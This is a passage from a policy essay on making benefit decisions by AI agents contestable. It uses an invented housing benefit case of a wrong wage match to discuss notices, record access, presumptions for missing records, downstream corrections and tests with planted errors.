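Landau and colleagues also say a system must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, so that the same inputs give the same output. Taken literally, this would rule out most agents built on language models, because two runs on the same inputs can differ. A more practical requirement would cover only the decision, not the whole run. The agent could gather the wage records in any order, but a fixed program would then decide whether they belonged to the claimant and calculate the benefit. Anyone with the records and the rule could repeat that step.

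### A wrong match in a housing benefit case

Suppose Ruth Ames earns £600 a month as a cleaner and receives £640 a month in housing benefit. An AI agent checks her income against employers' reports and finds that Harland Foods pays £2,900 a month to an "R. Ames" with her date of birth. The employee is actually Robert Ames, a stranger, but Harland left his National Insurance number off its report, and the agent's instructions allow a match on surname, initial and birth date when the number is missing.

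| Step | Ordinary log | Contestable record |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Income check, claim 88213" | The responsible office, the agent's owner and its limits |
| Data | "Wage search: 2 records" | Both reports as received; the Harland report matched without an insurance number |
| Rule | "Income £3,500: not eligible" | The income limit, the regulation and version 12 of the instructions |
| Approval | "Approved by officer 31" | The officer opened the agent's summary but neither wage report |
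| Payment | "Stop: OK" | Benefit to end on 1 May, confirmed by the payment system |
| Other systems | No entry | The council tax system received the new income and raised her bill by £38 a month |
| Notice | "Letter H7 sent" | The full letter, posted on 1 April and not returned |

The ordinary log accurately records what the agent did, but the income figure in it is wrong, and Ruth could not tell from it that the dispute is about Harland Foods. She could tell from the contestable record, which also shows that the match was weak and that the officer could not have noticed this from the documents they opened.

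*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that more detailed logs can expose personal data and workers' activity, and it rejects the idea that an agency should always log as much as possible. Recording which documents an officer opened is a form of surveillance. It is easier to justify if the agency uses the records only to review disputed decisions and not to rank staff by speed.

### Notice and a pause before payments stop

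A 1988 US law bars agencies from suspending, ending or reducing a person's federal benefits because of a data match until they have verified the information and given the person advance notice and a chance to contest it, according to the US Social Security Administration (SSA, 1997). Staff can skip the independent check for some data on benefits that federal programmes have paid.

The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* reports that the Government Accountability Office, a federal audit body, found agencies interpreting the scope of the computer matching law differently, partly because the official guidance was unclear. The law also exempts several uses of matching.

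The federal rules for American housing assistance, published online in the eCFR, cover a case close to Ruth's. If a match reveals an employer that a tenant did not disclose, the housing authority must ask that employer for information and may also check with the tenant. If the finding still counts against the tenant, the authority must promptly notify the tenant in writing and allow a challenge. It cannot cut the assistance before any required notice period has ended. The authority can skip the check if the sums are too small to suggest fraud or justify the expense.

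Even this might not protect Ruth. If the agency asked Harland Foods whether it employed an R. Ames born on her birthday, the company would truthfully say yes. The check has to test the link between the record and the person, for example by asking for the missing insurance number. Suppose the agency asked the wrong question and then sent this notice:

> We plan to stop your housing benefit of £640 a month on 1 May. Our records suggest that you have a second job at Harland Foods, which would put your income over the limit. A computer program linked this job to you by surname, initial and date of birth. The record has no National Insurance number, so it may belong to someone else. If you do not work there, tell us by 30 April by phone, online or at any office. You do not need to send proof. We will check, and we will keep paying you until we have decided. Your reference is 88213-04.

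The notice has to name the employer so that Ruth can deny working there. Naming the employer discloses something about Robert Ames, so the notice leaves out his first name and exact wage, which Ruth does not need. A reviewer can see both.

If the agency keeps paying until it has decided on an objection, it goes further than the housing regulation does, and some ineligible people would object just to collect another month's benefit. The cost depends heavily on how accurate the matches are. Suppose the agency delays stopping payments to 1,000 people for a month, at £640 each, and later recovers half of what it should not have paid. Each person among the 1,000 who was ineligible then costs it £320.

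| Share of planned stops that are wrong | Cost of the pause | Cost for each eligible household protected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £288,000 | £2,880 |
| 61%, as among HMRC's closed cases | £124,800 | About £205 |

The pause is clearly worthwhile at £205, because a household that misses a month's rent can lose its home. It is harder to justify at £2,880, and the agency might do better to improve its checks so that eligible people rarely receive a notice. It could also pause only the cases in which someone objects, and set itself a deadline for deciding them to limit how much anyone could gain from a false objection.

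### Access without a lawsuit

Ruth phones on 9 April and says that she has never worked for Harland Foods. Her call should be enough to start a review. If she wants more detail, she or an adviser should be able to quote the reference number and get her record within a fixed time, without giving a reason. Dutch parents, Canadian visa applicants and the New York detainees' lawyers all had to work much harder to get their records.

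*When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a correction route can exclude people who lack technical expertise, fluency in the dominant language, an account with the provider, or access to the screen of whoever gave the agent its task. In a benefits office, that screen belongs to an official. The paper recommends publishing who may bring a challenge, the minimum evidence they need, which organisation will review it, and what challengers can do if they cannot see the internal trace.

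The reviewer also has to accept evidence that the agent never considered. Landau and colleagues give the example of a programme that covers care for "medical necessity". An automated system may measure a few signs of necessity, but a patient should be able to prove it in other ways. South Africa's grant appeals broke this principle by excluding new evidence.

**Fraudsters could learn from the records.** A dishonest claimant might read Ruth's notice and realise that the agency is unsure about any wage report without an insurance number. But if the claimant denies having the job, the agency just asks the employer another question, so knowing this is of limited use. Criteria for choosing whom to investigate are more sensitive, because someone who knows them can avoid being checked at all. The agency could withhold those criteria from claimants, as long as an independent auditor sees them and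 the data on whom they select. Otherwise secrecy would also hide biased selection, as it could have in the Dutch student grant checks.

Suppliers may object that the records reveal trade secrets. Ruth needs only the wage report, the matching rule and the income limit, none of which is a trade secret. A dispute over whether the model treats some groups worse might require more. Landau and colleagues recommend contracts that stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. Such terms are easier to obtain before the agency buys the system than during a lawsuit. A tribunal could still restrict who reads sensitive technical files, as EU courts can in disputes over credit scores.

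Making decisions easier to challenge could also attract too many challenges. Landau and colleagues list "out-of-control" contestability as a subject for research, giving the example of AI bots that flood an agency with comments on a proposed rule. The same tools could write benefit appeals, which an agency would have to read. The evidence so far suggests that there are too few challenges, since most people with disputed fraud findings in Michigan or refused disability claims in Britain never challenged them. AI tools could increase the number of appeals, and some of the additional appeals would be justified.

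The agency should therefore sort challenges by the issue they raise. If 2,000 people object to matches made without an insurance number, it can decide once whether that method is acceptable and then check the individual wage reports. Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring the number and type of challenges, because a high rate may mean the system needs redesigning. An agency that limited challenges to save money would lose this information.

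### When records are missing

Suppose the agency had kept only the ordinary log and could no longer find the Harland report. An auditor applying Zhao's method would call the soundness of the match undecidable and report the lost record as a separate failure. Ruth would still need an answer, and Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the necessary evidence, but does not answer the question.

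A presumption in the person's favour would settle it, and EU product liability law has a model for this. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for harm from defective products, including software, marketed after 8 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has required, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. To get disclosure, claimants must first present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, and the court can protect trade secrets. Ruth could not use the directive for lost benefit, because it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data.

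The Dutch compensation scheme tried a much broader presumption when letters were missing, which also covered parents to whom the authority had written. Palmen (2026) told parliament that the authority sent an average of about 193,000 first letters a year from 2007 to 2018, and that 87% of parents answered either that letter or the reminder. Roughly 25,000 a year did not, though some of them may have replied in another way. A calculation like this before the scheme began would have shown how many people a rule about missing letters might reach.

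Palmen also explains that nobody can now say how much of the compensation depended on the presumption, because UHT did not systematically record the circumstances behind each finding. It had not foreseen the need and was trying to work quickly. An agency that corrects decisions in bulk should record a short reason for each correction, even when the person does not have to prove anything.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems:

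- The agency must first search every system that could hold the record, and log where it looked.
- If the record is still missing by a fixed deadline, the reviewer assumes that it would have supported the person on that point.
- The agency can rebut the assumption with other evidence, but not with the mere fact that the person didn't reply to a letter.

In Ruth's case, the reviewer would assume that the Harland wages were not hers. She would still have to meet the other conditions for housing benefit, such as paying rent. Someone who did have a second job would occasionally win under this rule. That is acceptable in a dispute over one month's income, since the agency chose what to keep and can improve its records. In a dispute over a €30,000 compensation payment, the agency should have longer to search.

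The presumption would arise less often if agencies kept records until the appeal deadline had passed and any challenge had ended. The same should apply to logs of who could change the records, which Auditdienst Rijk could no longer obtain for the Dutch letter register.

Longer retention increases the risk of leaks and misuse, so the agency could keep less as time passes. After the appeal period, it might delete the wage reports and letters but keep an index with the case number, amount, rule version and type of match. The index would be enough to find people affected by a fault discovered ten years later. The Dutch student finance agency has no such list for its early pilots. An agency adopting this proposal would have to reconcile it with national privacy law.

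### Correcting the other systems

An official asks Harland Foods for the missing insurance number, which turns out to be Robert's. On 16 April the official cancels the planned stop to Ruth's payments, so she never misses one. With older benefits software, the error might end there. But the agent has also sent the false income to the council tax system, and next month's income check would match the same Harland report to her again.

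In American housing, much of the work of correcting a record can fall on the tenant. In a 2011 notice, HUD, the federal housing department, told landlords that it could not correct data in its own income-checking system because only the source of the data could do so. If a landlord checked a disputed wage and found that it was wrong, the tenant was supposed to ask the employer in writing for a correction and give the landlord a copy of the request. HUD would pick up the change at its next data match.

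Making the source responsible is sensible because agencies that edit one another's data can create conflicting versions. But this procedure would not help Ruth, because the error is in the agency's link between her and Harland's wage report. The report itself is true apart from the missing number, so she cannot ask Harland to correct the agency's mistake.

The agency should break that link itself and mark the report as not hers, so that no later run uses it. It should then send the correction to every system listed in the "effects on other systems" entry and wait for each to confirm. In this example, the council tax office cancels the £38 increase and refunds anything Ruth has paid. The agency writes to tell her what it has corrected and where the false income came from. Another reason to tell her, from HUD's notice, is that wrong income data can be a sign of identity theft.

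Corrections are harder to get to systems that received the data indirectly. The agency may know that it sent the data to the council tax office, but not that the office passed it to a debt collector. Each recipient would need the same duty to forward corrections. No agency can impose that duty on the others by itself, but lawmakers could, or agencies could make it a condition of sharing data.

### Searching for other people

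Ruth's successful challenge revealed an instruction that could affect anyone whose employer leaves out an insurance number, so someone should now look for those people. Landau and colleagues say that challenges can help to discover systemic errors, but they do not recommend a search after each one. Agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands have carried out large reviews after scandals or court rulings, but searching routinely after a single phone call is only a proposal.

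The agency searches the 18,000 income checks the agent has made since the instruction took effect. In this invented case, the results are:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Income checks | 18,000 |
| Relied on a wage report without an insurance number | 240 |
| Led to a cut or stop in benefit | 90 |
| Cut or stop based on someone else's wage report | 31 |

The record has a separate field for the type of match, so staff need to check only the 240 cases without an insurance number, starting with the 90 in which the match led to benefit being cut or stopped. If the record contained only the agent's statement that it had "confirmed the claimant's identity", staff might have to redo all 18,000 checks. The agency restores the benefit of the 31 people, including those who never complained or had already lost an appeal. It also sends corrections for any false matches among the other 150, since another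 system may have used the wrong income even though the housing benefit did not change.

A search for one feature can miss related errors. For example, the agent may also have misread a digit and confused two people whose reports did include insurance numbers. Staff could check a random sample of 300 other matches. If they found no errors, the error rate among all the other matches would probably be below 1% (3 divided by 300). Finding even two errors would justify a wider search.

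Not every successful challenge needs this much work. If Ruth had won because she produced a new tenancy agreement, there would be no fault to look for. The official could record the cause as new evidence, a one-off mistake or a possible shared fault, and only the last would require a search. Officials would have an incentive to label possible shared faults as one-off mistakes, so someone outside the team that runs the agent should review a sample of those labels.

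### Testing with planted errors

An agency could test before launch whether any of this works. Landau and colleagues recommend testing the challenge process with realistic cases, and add that nobody in the test should be worse off than under the old system. In its guidance, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that human reviewers make a real contribution. Zhao proposes planting known violations in a set of records, deleting some of the evidence and seeing whether auditors reach the right verdict, but has not tried it. None of these tests measures whether an affected person gets a wrong decision reversed.

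A fuller test would run on a copy of the benefits system, with invented claimants and no real payments. The organisers would create 400 wrong decisions and 400 correct ones. The errors would include wrong matches, duplicate wage reports, outdated rules, missing approvals and letters that never arrived. Volunteers who have claimed benefits would each receive a description of one claimant's circumstances and any notice the system sent, then decide whether to challenge the decision. Caseworkers would review the challenges without knowing which decisions were wrong.

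Half the cases would use the ordinary letter and log, and half the contestable record, assigned at random. The results might look like this:

| Invented result | Ordinary log | Contestable record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions planted | 200 | 200 |
| Challenged | 70 | 120 |
| Reversed within 30 days | 20 | 60 |
| Reversed within 90 days | 50 | 90 |
| Correct decisions reversed by mistake, out of 200 | 6 | 10 |

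The share reversed within 90 days rises from 25% to 45%. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about nine points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The margin would be wider if a few caseworkers handled most of the cases. Including correct decisions matters because a caseworker who approved every challenge would otherwise get a perfect score.

The measure of correction time should include every planted error, even those that nobody reverses. If the organisers counted only reversed errors, a system that corrected five easy mistakes in a day and left the other 195 uncorrected would have an excellent average. Reporting the share of all planted errors reversed by day 30 and day 90 avoids this.

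The organisers should also plant a shared fault, such as a faulty instruction that affects 50 of the invented claimants, then count how many of the other 49 receive a correction after the first one wins. To test the presumption, they could delete the wage report in some cases and see what the reviewer does. They should include one rule that the software applies perfectly but that has no legal basis. An agency that reversed individual results under that rule but kept using it would repeat the central failure of Robodebt.

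The test would probably overstate how many people challenge wrong decisions. Volunteers know they are in a study and have no illness, debt or fear of the agency to discourage them. The comparison between the two halves is more reliable, because this problem affects both halves. The organisers can plant only errors they have thought of, so the agency would still need to check random samples of real decisions after launch.

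An outside body, such as an ombudsman or audit office, should run the test and publish the results. Cobbe and colleagues see a role for oversight bodies in defining what reviewability means in practice. The agency would set minimum results beforehand, such as reversing at least half of the planted errors within 60 days. If the system fell short, the agency would have to improve it or keep human officials in charge of the decisions. Landau and colleagues call the second option an "off-ramp" and acknowledge that it is hard to take once an agency has spent heavily on a system, which is a good reason to run the test before signing the full contract.
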